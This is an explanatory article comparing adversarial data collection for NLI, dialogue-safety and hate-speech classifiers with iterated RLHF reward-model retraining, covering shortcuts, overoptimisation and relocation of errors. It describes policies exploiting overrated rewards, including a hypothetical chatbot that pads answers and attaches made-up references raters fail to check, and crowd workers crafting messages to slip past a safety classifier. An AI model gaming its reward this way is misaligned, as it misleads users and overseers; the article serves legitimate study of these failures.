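# Dynamic adversarial data collection as a precedent for retraining reward models on fresh policy samples

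## The two processes and what convergence would mean

Dynamic adversarial data collection is a way to build training data for language-processing models. In each round, people write examples meant to fool the current model, other people check the labels, and developers retrain the model on the results. In the next round, people try to fool the retrained model. Researchers in natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, adopted the method in 2019.

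Developers of large language models use a similar process, called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (iterated RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. The trained language model tends to produce text that the reward model overrates, so developers collect fresh human judgements on that text, retrain the reward model and repeat the process.

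People use both procedures expecting that a model will have few mistakes left if they keep finding them and training them away. But each fix may just cause a different mistake. The NLI experiments came first and their questions have agreed right answers, so they are a natural basis for predicting whether retraining a reward model will converge.

### NLI and its shortcuts

An NLI example pairs a premise with a hypothesis. The model has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," then "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might or might not be true.

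That example comes from the instructions for the crowd workers who wrote SNLI, which along with the more varied MultiNLI became a standard training set for the task. Each worker saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Working fast, they fell into habits that revealed the answers. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. Its accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label gives 34.3%, and 53.9% on MultiNLI, where guessing that way gives 35.4%.

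Words like "nobody" and "never" indicated contradictions, presumably because negating a statement is the quickest way to contradict it. "Animal" and "outdoors" indicated entailments, quite possibly because workers had just read those words in the instructions. Neutral hypotheses tended to be long. Full NLI models, which are also given the premise, relied on the same cues. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues retested scored 93.4% on SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest.

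Such clues are shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature a model relies on that correlates with the right answer in its training data but does not make the answer right.

Word overlap between premise and hypothesis is another shortcut. "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge", although every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counts 2,158 MultiNLI training examples with complete overlap and entailment, but only 261 with complete overlap and no entailment. The paper introduces HANS, a test set in which overlap points to the wrong answer half the time. BERT, then a leading model, scored 84% on MultiNLI. On the misleading half of HANS, BERT and three other models mostly scored below 10%, where chance is 50%. Difficulty can't explain those low scores, because crowd workers scored 77% on the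 misleading half and 75% on the other.

These shortcuts have persisted beyond the models that first displayed them. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the words that most strongly signal a contradiction. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also found hypothesis-only clues in data written by language models instead of crowd workers. NLI has mostly fallen out of use as a benchmark. According to *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3's was the only major language model release up to that point to report an NLI score.

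### Reward models and policy training

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number, $R(x,y)$. Nobody knows what the number ought to be, so developers train on comparisons instead. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the numbers to the choices:

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_0)\big)}$$

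The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_0$ to $y_1$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts $R$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) points out, so the scale has no natural zero. More importantly for iterated RLHF, the comparisons constrain $R$ only for the sort of response people saw, and its scores for other responses are extrapolations.

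The language model that developers train against this score is the policy, written $\pi$. They want high reward, but they also want the policy to stay recognisably close to where it started, so they subtract a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy, usually a model already fine-tuned on human-written examples. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from it, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. OpenAI's InstructGPT used a penalty of this kind, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives guarding against overuse of the reward model as the reason. The objective has an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states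 compactly:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\tau\big)$$

This is the optimal policy for a given reward model. Training only approximates it, but the formula shows why small scoring errors matter. Suppose the reward model overrates an odd kind of response by one point. With $\tau = 0.5$, the optimal policy is about 7 times likelier to produce that response, relative to the alternatives, than it would be if the score were accurate. With $\tau = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. An exploit is an output like this, which the reward model scores well above its true quality and the policy has come to produce regularly. As the penalty gets weaker, the policy's output concentrates more on the responses that the reward model overrates most.

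### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels cost too much to track true quality throughout training, so they used the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward, in place of human judgement. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. Overoptimisation is the stretch past the peak, where the score rises while true quality drops.

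More comparisons and bigger reward models both helped. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold reward at a given distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

For reinforcement learning they fitted the gold reward with a simple curve, in which $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for a given reward model:

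$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

They also worked out on paper what iterated RLHF should gain. Split the distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, and assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same throughout. Each round then contributes $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$, and the total comes to

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

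The gain over a single round is $\beta d\log k$. Taken literally, the formula implies that the best attainable gold reward grows in proportion to $k$ if there is no limit on how far the policy can move, because each round climbs to its own peak and stops there. Gao and colleagues say the formula must break down beyond some number of rounds, and they left the experiment to others. The formula assumes that the reward model's weaknesses are no worse in round ten than in round one, which is roughly what the experiment would need to test.

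The same rise and fall appears well beyond that first setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods with no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the simulation with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the amount of data. The peak gold reward grew very slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the square-root term by about 40%. Their theory assumes, however, that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards. Iterated RLHF deliberately violates that assumption by collecting comparisons on samples from the latest policy. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work, so their law gives the baseline rate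 that iteration would have to beat.

### One round of each process

The NLI column below follows the procedure in *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the first large dataset of this kind for the task. The other column follows the general scheme in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025).

| Step | Dynamic adversarial data collection | Iterated RLHF |
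|---|---|---|
| 1. Who searches for errors | People write hypotheses, trying to make the current NLI model give the wrong label | Policy training pushes the reward score up and, along the way, turns up responses that the reward model overrates |
| 2. Who labels them | Other people confirm or reject the writer's label | People compare pairs of on-policy samples, meaning responses drawn from the current policy; in simulations a gold reward model does this |
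| 3. What developers retrain | The NLI model, on the earlier data plus the new examples | The reward model, on the new comparisons, with or without the earlier ones |
| 4. What starts the next round | Writers face the retrained NLI model | Developers train a policy against the retrained reward model and draw new samples from it |

In iterated RLHF, step 2 is relabelling. In the NLI process, step 2 gives the fooling rate, which is the share of written examples that the model gets wrong and that other people confirm are correctly labelled. The two processes find errors differently, since an NLI writer looks for them deliberately and a policy only drifts towards them during training.

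### Three meanings of "converges"

People who say that such a process converges may have any of three things in mind, and they need separate names.

*Search convergence* means that errors become harder to find. In NLI, the fooling rate falls, or writers need more attempts per success. In iterated RLHF, raters find fewer overrated responses among the on-policy samples. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a paper introducing a web platform for this kind of collection, proposes a falling error rate against human writers as a concrete measure of progress. Collection already produces the numbers for this measure, but they depend on the searchers as well as the model. Nie and colleagues add the condition that the annotators stay equally good and the passages equally hard. The rate also falls when writers get bored or raters can't see a particular kind of mistake.

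*Test convergence* means that error falls on a fixed test that other people built without reference to the model in the loop. HANS could serve as this test for NLI, and RewardBench, a public collection of ranked response pairs, could do so for reward models. A fixed test makes rounds comparable, but it catches only the errors its builders thought of. Measured error may also level off above zero. Madaan and colleagues reviewed 40 MultiNLI answers that counted as errors for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, and found that all of them were open to some dispute.

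*Optimum convergence* means that the gap between reward score and true quality closes at the policy's own optimum. Developers retrain the reward model, train a policy against it as far as training will go, and compare the scores of the policy's outputs with their true quality. This type of convergence matters most of the three for a deployed system, because users see only the policy's outputs. It has no exact counterpart in NLI.

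A good test result is some evidence about the optimum, but weaker evidence than the wide use of such tests suggests. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built ten reward models by flipping different shares of the labels in their training data, and used each in turn as the gold reward for the other nine. They compared accuracy on RewardBench with how far the resulting policies fell short of a policy trained directly on the gold reward. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the top-scoring one, and 0.61 for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

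One possible cause is the test material. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on other models' outputs may mislead, since the reward model is used to score on-policy ones. This is plausible, but when Wen and colleagues tested on responses from the model they were about to optimise, the correlation rose only slightly under PPO, to 0.65, and fell under best-of-n, to 0.64.

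It is also not enough to test a reward model on the policy it was trained alongside. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned a reward from comparisons while training a policy to control a simulated running robot. They then froze the reward and trained a second policy on it from scratch. The more training the original policy had between rounds of labelling, the better it ran and the worse the second policy did. They hypothesise that the comparisons were concentrated among good runs, with too few covering the poor runs a new policy goes through early in training. This was a toy task with a synthetic rater, but it suggests that a claim of optimum convergence is weak if the reward hasn't been tested by training a new policy on it.

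Search convergence can occur on its own, as a hypothetical case shows. A library trains a chatbot to answer reference questions, and its reward model overrates padded answers. In round one, raters find that the reward model overrates 30 of 100 on-policy samples, nearly all of them padded. After retraining, they find 12 in round two and 4 in round three. Meanwhile, the policy has started attaching made-up references. The raters don't look references up, so they mark those answers as good, and each retraining raises the reward model's scores for them.

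Before the first round, a librarian put together 500 test pairs and checked every reference. The reward model initially favoured the worse answer in 100 of them, 70 because of padding and 30 because of false references. After round three, errors are much harder for the raters to find, but the model still favours the worse answer in 100 of the test pairs, now 10 because of padding and 90 because of false references. A policy trained to its optimum still gets 8 points from the reward model and 5 from the librarian.

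This outcome is relocation, in which closing one shortcut or exploit leads to reliance on another. Relocation is compatible with search convergence, and can even produce it, if the new error lies where the searchers don't look. A fixed test detects relocation only if it covers both the old error and the new one. If the librarian had tested only for padding, the count would have dropped from 70 to 10 and the repair would have looked like a success. Relocation keeps the gap at the optimum open, but the gap may narrow as relocation continues if a new exploit does less damage than the one it replaced.

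Before anyone ran the process in rounds, NLI researchers had found small cases where removing one shortcut could introduce another. Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting every contradiction that contained the word "no", but saw that "no" would then occur mostly in neutral and entailed examples and become a clue against contradiction. McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT with extra examples that broke the link between overlap and entailment, which generally worked very well. But when they held back the passive sentences that do entail their hypotheses, while leaving in many that don't, BERT scored 0% on the missing kind. It had probably replaced "high overlap means entailment" with "a passive premise means no entailment". Wolf and colleagues similarly ask whether repeated retraining in iterated RLHF resolves overoptimisation, postpones it or keeps bringing it back in different forms.

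## Adversarial NLI and Dynabench, 2019 to 2021

### A precursor in dialogue safety

Earlier in 2019, before the first large adversarial NLI dataset came out, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) tried the same cycle on offensive chat messages in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They started with a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowd workers wrote messages that they considered unfit for a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance but hoped the classifier would mark as safe. Workers could earn five points in a session and had two tries at each. Once the team had 1,000 successful messages, it retrained the classifier and had the workers attack it again. From round two on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

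The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in round one to 2.56 in round two and 1.6 in round three. They also used less profanity. It appeared in 18.2% of the offensive messages in a comparison task with no classifier to beat, but in 2.6%, 1.5% and 1.2% of those in the three adversarial rounds. Workers turned instead to negation, figures of speech and insults that depend on background knowledge.

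Retraining helped against these attacks. On unseen messages from round three, the final classifier had an F1 score of 59.9, compared with 13.7 for a classifier retrained on the comparison messages. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed offensive messages and false alarms.

But workers earned points only for getting an offensive message past the classifier, not for finding harmless messages that it wrongly flagged. These false alarms became more common on the original Wikipedia test. Of the comments that the original classifier flagged, 85.3% were offensive. That figure fell to 78.6% after round one, 73.3% after round two and 71.4% after round three. It was 82.2% for the classifier trained on the comparison messages. This is a mild case of relocation, in which the new errors were of a kind that workers had no incentive to look for.

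The workers' low average score in round three also depended on the rules, which had them write standalone messages. Dinan and colleagues ran a further round in which workers saw part of a conversation and wrote the next line, and the average went back up to 2.89. The classifier was given only one message at a time, so it could not use the context that makes "Yes, you should definitely do it!", harmless by itself, a cruel answer to "Should I hurt myself?"

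### How an ANLI round worked

Nie and colleagues applied the cycle to NLI with Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset of about 169,000 examples collected over three rounds. In each round, crowd workers received a passage of several sentences and a target label, and had to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would get wrong. One round 3 worker got a news item about a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The target label was entailment, which the instructions paraphrased as "definitely correct", and the worker wrote "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field."

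The model predicted "neutral", so the worker had succeeded. The worker then had to explain the mistake, and guessed that the word "believe" had made the statement look uncertain. If the model had predicted the correct label, the worker would have seen its probability for each label and tried again. Workers had up to 5 tries in round 1 and 10 in later rounds.

Two other people then checked the label. If both agreed with the writer, the example counted as a verified error, and if they split, a third person decided. If the verifiers agreed with each other on a different label, the example went into the training set only. Nie's team discarded examples with no agreement.

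The training set also included unverified hypotheses that the model had classified correctly, while the test sets contained only verified model errors. Some test examples came from writers who contributed nothing to the training data, so that the team could check whether models were just learning the writers' habits. After all three rounds, a RoBERTa model scored 53.7% on the whole test set and 49.7% on the examples by these unseen writers, a gap the team considered negligible. At the end of each round, the team retrained the model and made the new version the next target.

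### How far the fooling rate fell

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | BERT | RoBERTa ensemble | RoBERTa ensemble | RoBERTa ensemble |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Mixed | Wikipedia |
| Model disagreed with writer | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% |
| Fooling rate (verified errors) | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
| Tries, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) | 7.4 (5) |
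| Seconds per verified error, mean (median) | 199 (125) | 355 (189) | 284 (157) | 337 (190) |

The fooling rate more than halved after round 1 and fell again on Wikipedia passages in round 3, and writers needed more tries to fool the model. This is search convergence, but most of it happened between rounds 1 and 2, when several things changed at once. RoBERTa, a stronger model, replaced BERT. A model picked at random from a group of RoBERTa models answered each attempt, so writers could no longer keep probing a single one. The new models had also trained on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset recast as NLI. The limit on tries doubled, which probably lowered the rate a little, since the extra attempts all went to passages where the writer had already failed five times.

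Rounds 2 and 3 give a cleaner comparison because the architecture and rules stayed the same, and the main change to the model was another 45,000 training examples from round 2. Round 3 added news, fiction, how-to guides and transcripts of speech, but on Wikipedia passages alone the fooling rate fell by about a seventh, from 8.07% to 6.92%. The median time per verified error hardly changed. More practised writers may have hidden some further improvement, but retraining probably accounts for much less of the overall fall than it appears to from the headline figures. A later study addressed this problem by running twenty rounds on the same ten passages.

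In round 1, human verifiers confirmed 62% of the apparent errors, cases where the model disagreed with the writer. In rounds 2 and 3 they confirmed only about 49%, so without verification about half of the apparent errors in those rounds would have had doubtful labels. Unconfirmed cases fell from 11.4% of all hypotheses in round 1 to 8.5% in round 2 and 8.9% in round 3, a much slower decline than that of confirmed errors. As a model improves, a growing share of its apparent errors are the writers' mistakes. Nie and colleagues found that verified errors made much better training data than the same number of unverified examples. In the later rounds, models trained only on unverified examples did no better than chance.

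### What one round teaches for the next

If writers are running out of model errors to find, training on one round should improve a model's accuracy on the next. The table shows accuracy on each round's test set, where guessing would give 33%. "Target" marks the model that writers were trying to fool with that test set.

| Model and training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
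| BERT, SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0 (target) | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| BERT, plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| BERT, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| BERT, plus rounds 1 to 3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| RoBERTa, plus round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 (target) | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 (target) |
| RoBERTa, plus rounds 1 to 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

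RoBERTa's score on round 2 falls from 24.2% to 19.3% after training on round 1, but this isn't evidence that the training made it worse. The model that scored 19.3% was round 2's target, and every item in that test was chosen because it fooled a member of the ensemble, so a low score was inevitable. If the target had been a single model, it would have scored exactly zero, as BERT did in round 1.

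BERT's scores are better evidence, because it was never a target after round 1. Training on round 1 raised its score from 28.9% to 32.6% on round 2 and from 28.8% to 29.3% on round 3. With test sets of 1,000 and 1,200 items, the first gain is only just larger than noise would explain and the second is indistinguishable from zero. Both scores are still below chance. The same data helped much more on round 1 itself, where it raised the score of RoBERTa, which had not been the target in that round, from 54.0% to 68.7%. Round 2's data likewise raised BERT's score by 12.6 points on round 2 but only 4.1 on round 3.

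So most of what a model learned from a round applied only to that round. The models may still have learned something general, because the low transfer is partly a product of how the procedure selects items. The writers in round 2 were attacking a model that had already trained on round 1, so hypotheses that were easy after that training usually failed to fool it and never reached the test set. BERT was not the target, but it had learned from the same examples as the target.

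The table shows that each round of retraining left many errors uncorrected. Most of these errors probably existed before retraining, since models with no ANLI training also scored below chance on rounds 2 and 3. The results are only weak evidence that retraining created new errors.

Fixed tests avoid the selection problem. Nie and colleagues compared RoBERTa with and without the ANLI data on stress tests that other researchers had published in 2018. Adding the data raised accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and by four to five points on antonyms. It changed accuracy by less than one point on negation and word overlap, the two tests closest to the classic NLI shortcuts. The paper reports marked improvement on both, but relative to a much older system, and RoBERTa without ANLI data already showed nearly all of that improvement. Before testing, the team also tuned every model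 on each test's own development examples, which may have hidden some differences.

The scores of models that never read the passage are better evidence of relocation. A RoBERTa model trained only on the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI scored 33.1%, 29.4% and 32.2% on the three ANLI tests, so the old giveaway words had stopped working. A hypothesis-only model that was also trained on ANLI scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%, which shows that writers had removed one set of clues but left another. The cause may be the kind of reversal Gururangan's team had worried about with the word "no", since writers will avoid a giveaway word once the model has learned it.

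The full RoBERTa model, which also read the passages, scored only 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3, about two points more than the hypothesis-only version. Nie and colleagues attribute the small gap to the difficulty of the tests. They are probably right, but the small gap also means the new clues could account for most of the model's above-chance accuracy.

### Which inferences fooled the models

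One would expect writers to change tactics as the model learned. If round 1's target model was weak on numbers, round 1's data would teach the next model about numbers, and writers would have to try something else. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) set out this reasoning in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* and examined the errors in detail. A linguist spent several hundred hours tagging all 3,200 development examples with the kinds of inference they required. A second linguist tagged 200 of them, and the two agreed 92% of the time on the main categories.

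The tags at first appear to confirm the expectation. Numerical reasoning, such as working out an age from two dates, appeared in 40.8% of examples in round 1, 38.5% in round 2 and 20.3% in round 3. Basic inferences, which include negation, comparison and word meaning, rose from 31.4% to 41.2% and then 50.2%.

However, the passages changed in round 3 as well. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, and 39.7% of all examples on Wikipedia passages involved numbers, compared with 17.2% for news, 10.5% for how-to guides and 3.5% for fiction. The Wikipedia figure appears to pool 2,200 examples from all three rounds. If so, subtracting rounds 1 and 2 leaves about 80 numerical examples among the 200 Wikipedia examples in round 3, or 40%, the same share as in round 1. The same subtraction puts basic inferences at about 42% of those 200 examples, hardly more than in round 2. The only clear shift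 left is the ten-point rise in basic inferences between rounds 1 and 2, when RoBERTa also replaced BERT.

The models could still have been learning about numbers while the numerical share held steady, because the fooling rate on Wikipedia passages fell from 18.33% to 6.92% over the same period. Multiplying that rate by the numerical share shows that numerical errors fell from roughly 7.5% of all hypotheses to 2.8%. At this level of detail, ANLI looks more like a general reduction in errors than a shift from one type to another. These categories are very broad, though, and a model could easily swap one shortcut for another within "numerical reasoning".

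### Fairness to the target

Because the test items come from one model's failures, they may overstate how bad that model is compared with others. Phang, Chen and colleagues tested this on ANLI in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), using a range of models trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI. About half scored at chance on round 1, and nearly all did on rounds 2 and 3, except the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer model. RoBERTa-large, the target in rounds 2 and 3, scored markedly below chance, which suggests a penalty for being the target on top of the items' general difficulty. Phang and colleagues draw no strong conclusions because they had only two target models to examine.

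Phang and colleagues had much more data on a related method, in which an algorithm filters an existing dataset and keeps only the examples that are hard for a chosen target model. They tried 18 target models on four datasets. Nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking when it was the target. On the two NLI datasets, filtering with stronger models also left more examples on which human annotators disagreed. Phang and colleagues advise against using the target to measure how difficult an adversarial dataset is. For the same reason, a target's score on its own round is weak evidence of progress, and improvement is easier to judge with models that played no part in the selection.

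### Dynabench and the hate speech rounds

Kiela and colleagues built the Dynabench platform so that such rounds could continue indefinitely. It opened with four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. In the fourth NLI round, writers tried to fool two models with different architectures, which made the data less likely to reflect the quirks of one model. The passages came from a more varied set of Wikipedia articles.

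The Dynabench paper lists 170,294 NLI examples, about 1,000 more than ANLI contained, and a fooling rate of 33.24%. ANLI's overall rate was 9.52%, so 33.24% cannot be the average over all the examples and is probably the rate for the fourth round. If so, it was nearly four times the round 3 rate, presumably because the passages, the interface and the writers were different. A fooling rate that falls over successive rounds in one set-up may not keep falling in another.

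Hate speech detection had the most complete set of rounds. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) hired and trained 20 annotators instead of using crowd workers, and collected about 10,000 entries per round. They used RoBERTa in every round, so a change of architecture can't explain their results, but the instructions for writing entries did change.

| Round | What writers did | Error rate |
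|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented content freely | 54.7% |
| 2 | Worked from a list of known weaknesses | 34.3% |
| 3 | Adapted real hateful content from the web | 27.8% |
| 4 | Did the same, each focusing on one target group | 27.7% |

From round 2 on, writers made half of the entries by slightly editing existing ones to flip their labels, without feedback from the model. This makes round 1 hard to compare with the rest. Rounds 3 and 4 are more alike, and the error rate stopped falling between them. Vidgen and colleagues point out that their writers were getting better at the job, so the model could have improved even though the rate stayed flat.

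The test results suggest that the model really had levelled off. On round 4's test set, the third classifier had an F1 score of 74.8, far above the second's 60.9, but the fourth reached only 76.0. On the other three test sets, the fourth scored within about a point of the third, in either direction. The training mix may be partly responsible. Vidgen's team had included round 2's data 100 times when training the third classifier, but added round 3's data only once for the fourth. They chose these proportions using development data, but round 3's examples were still a tiny part of the mix.

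Accuracy on HateCheck, a fixed suite of 3,728 test cases, rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the fourth. This is the strongest sign of test convergence in these early projects, but the list of weaknesses that writers used in round 2 largely overlapped with HateCheck, and 21 entries matched its test cases almost word for word.

HateCheck also showed an increase in false alarms that later retraining largely corrected. After the first retraining, on data that was 65% hateful, the classifier recognised 91% of the hateful cases but only 67% of the harmless ones, which was worse than before retraining. By the fourth classifier, the figures were 95% and 93%. Dinan's classifier had also started to raise more false alarms, but its problem kept growing. The rules probably explain the difference. In the hate speech project, a harmless entry that the model flagged counted as a successful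 attack, so writers looked for such entries and retraining could correct the error.

Labels became harder to verify as the content became subtler. Annotator agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4. Some of the drop reflects a larger share of implicit abuse, which people tend to disagree about, but the later rounds still trained the classifier on less certain labels.

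### Forgetting and other objections

Of the possible criticisms of Dynabench that Kiela and colleagues address, the most important for convergence is that progress might be cyclical. Annotators would concentrate on the model's latest weakness, developers would train it away, and the model would forget what it learned earlier. Kiela and colleagues accept that this could happen. They propose keeping every old test set, much as software developers keep old tests, and evaluating each new model on all of them as well as on good static tests. They argue that as long as people do this, "any model biases will be fixed in the limit" by annotators who exploit them.

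The first half of this reply has good support. ANLI kept the data from all earlier rounds in its training sets, and BERT's score on round 1 hardly changed (57.3% to 57.2%) when round 3's data was added. In the hate speech project, a classifier trained only on round 4 had an F1 score of 72.3 on round 1's test set, while the fourth classifier, which had also trained on the earlier rounds, scored 92.0. Keeping the old data seems to prevent most forgetting, at least over three or four rounds.

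The claim about the limit is much more speculative. For it to hold, annotators would have to be able to find every bias, have a reason to look for it and agree on the right label. Dinan's annotators had no reason to look for false alarms, and the falling agreement in the hate speech rounds casts doubt on whether annotators would agree on labels. A later formal model in which progress stalls after three rounds also counts against the claim.

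Another objection is that people trying to fool a model write unnatural text, and Kiela and colleagues agree that this is a real risk. They cite a question-answering study in which training only on adversarial questions made models worse at ordinary ones, while training on both kinds preserved or slightly improved performance on ordinary questions. They also concede that nobody can collect data against models that don't exist yet, and hope that a mixture of current architectures will approximate them well enough.

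Adversarial examples are also more expensive to collect. An ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, and the price is likely to rise as models become harder to fool. Finally, the method needs a clear way to tell when a model is wrong. Text generation tasks have no answer key, and one suggestion is simply to ask annotators whether the output is good enough.

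Dynabench later passed to MLCommons, a consortium that runs machine learning benchmarks. By then it had more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 examples. MLCommons planned to use it for DataPerf, a competition on dataset quality, which is a broader aim than repeatedly attacking a single model.

### ANLI scores since then

ANLI remained difficult for years. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues found that ANLI was the hardest of the five NLI benchmarks they used, and none of the six base models they tested, including Llama 3.1 405B, scored above 70% on round 3. In *Pushing the boundary on Natural Language Inference*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model that fits on one graphics card in compressed form. The model scored 79.8%, 70.8% and 66.1% on the three rounds, and reinforcement learning on round 3's training examples raised these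 scores to 83.9%, 75.1% and 72.2%.

RoBERTa had reached 44.4% on round 3 after training on the whole dataset. Qwen later scored 28 points higher. About 22 of those points came before Miralles-González's team trained it on ANLI, and training on the adversarial examples added the other 6. Qwen may have seen some of ANLI during pretraining, which could inflate its score, and Miralles-González and colleagues acknowledge this general risk. Madaan and colleagues found virtually no such inflation in two models they had trained themselves. Better pretraining therefore seems to have fixed more of the errors ANLI exposed than further adversarial training did.

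Models probably have little room left to improve on round 3. Individual verifiers agreed with the writer's label about 84% of the time, which roughly indicates how well a careful person would do, and current frontier models are much stronger than Qwen2.5-32B. Researchers still use the dataset as a test. *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026) uses round 3 to study how to choose examples for prompts. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) reports that 600,000 extra training pairs from MultiNLI and FEVER improved its ANLI accuracy by only 0.6 points, so ordinary data still helps little with adversarial items.

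In the 2025 experiment, training also reduced reliance on one shortcut but slightly increased reliance on another. After reinforcement learning on round 3, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose from 91.0% to 98.2% on the HANS items that test for reliance on word overlap. Its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 92.4% on the items that test whether a model assumes that a sentence entails every clause inside it. For example, "If the train is late, Ana will drive" does not entail "The train is late." The 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern in that comparison, although the 14-billion model's loss was only a third of a percentage point.

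## Twenty rounds on ten passages

ANLI had no control group. Replacing some SNLI and MultiNLI data with the same amount of ANLI data improved models, as Kiela and colleagues point out, but the datasets also differ in their passages, writers and instructions. To isolate the effect of writing against a model, researchers have to give people the same passages and randomly assign only some of them to write against a model.

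### A randomised comparison in question answering

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran this experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. The task was to answer a question by picking out words from a passage. They took the first 100 words of 10,000 Wikipedia articles and had crowd workers write five questions about each passage. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a newer model called ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions with no model present. Everyone earned $0.75 for a set of five, and the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong. The 741 writers produced more than 150,000 questions, and the project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

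The team then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first contained the questions that had fooled BERT. The second was drawn at random from all the questions the BERT group had written, and the third from those written by the group with no model. Each passage had the same number of questions in all three sets. The table shows how RoBERTa, which neither adversarial group had attacked, scored after training on each set. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the marked words.

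| Training questions | Adversarial test (vs RoBERTa) | Adversarial test (vs BERT) | BioASQ | NewsQA | TriviaQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 21.9 | 30.2 | 35.6 | 33.8 | 37.0 | 34.1 |
| Random, from the BERT group | 21.3 | 31.3 | 40.4 | 39.5 | 43.3 | 38.1 |
| Ordinary, no model | 12.8 | 20.0 | 41.3 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 24.4 |

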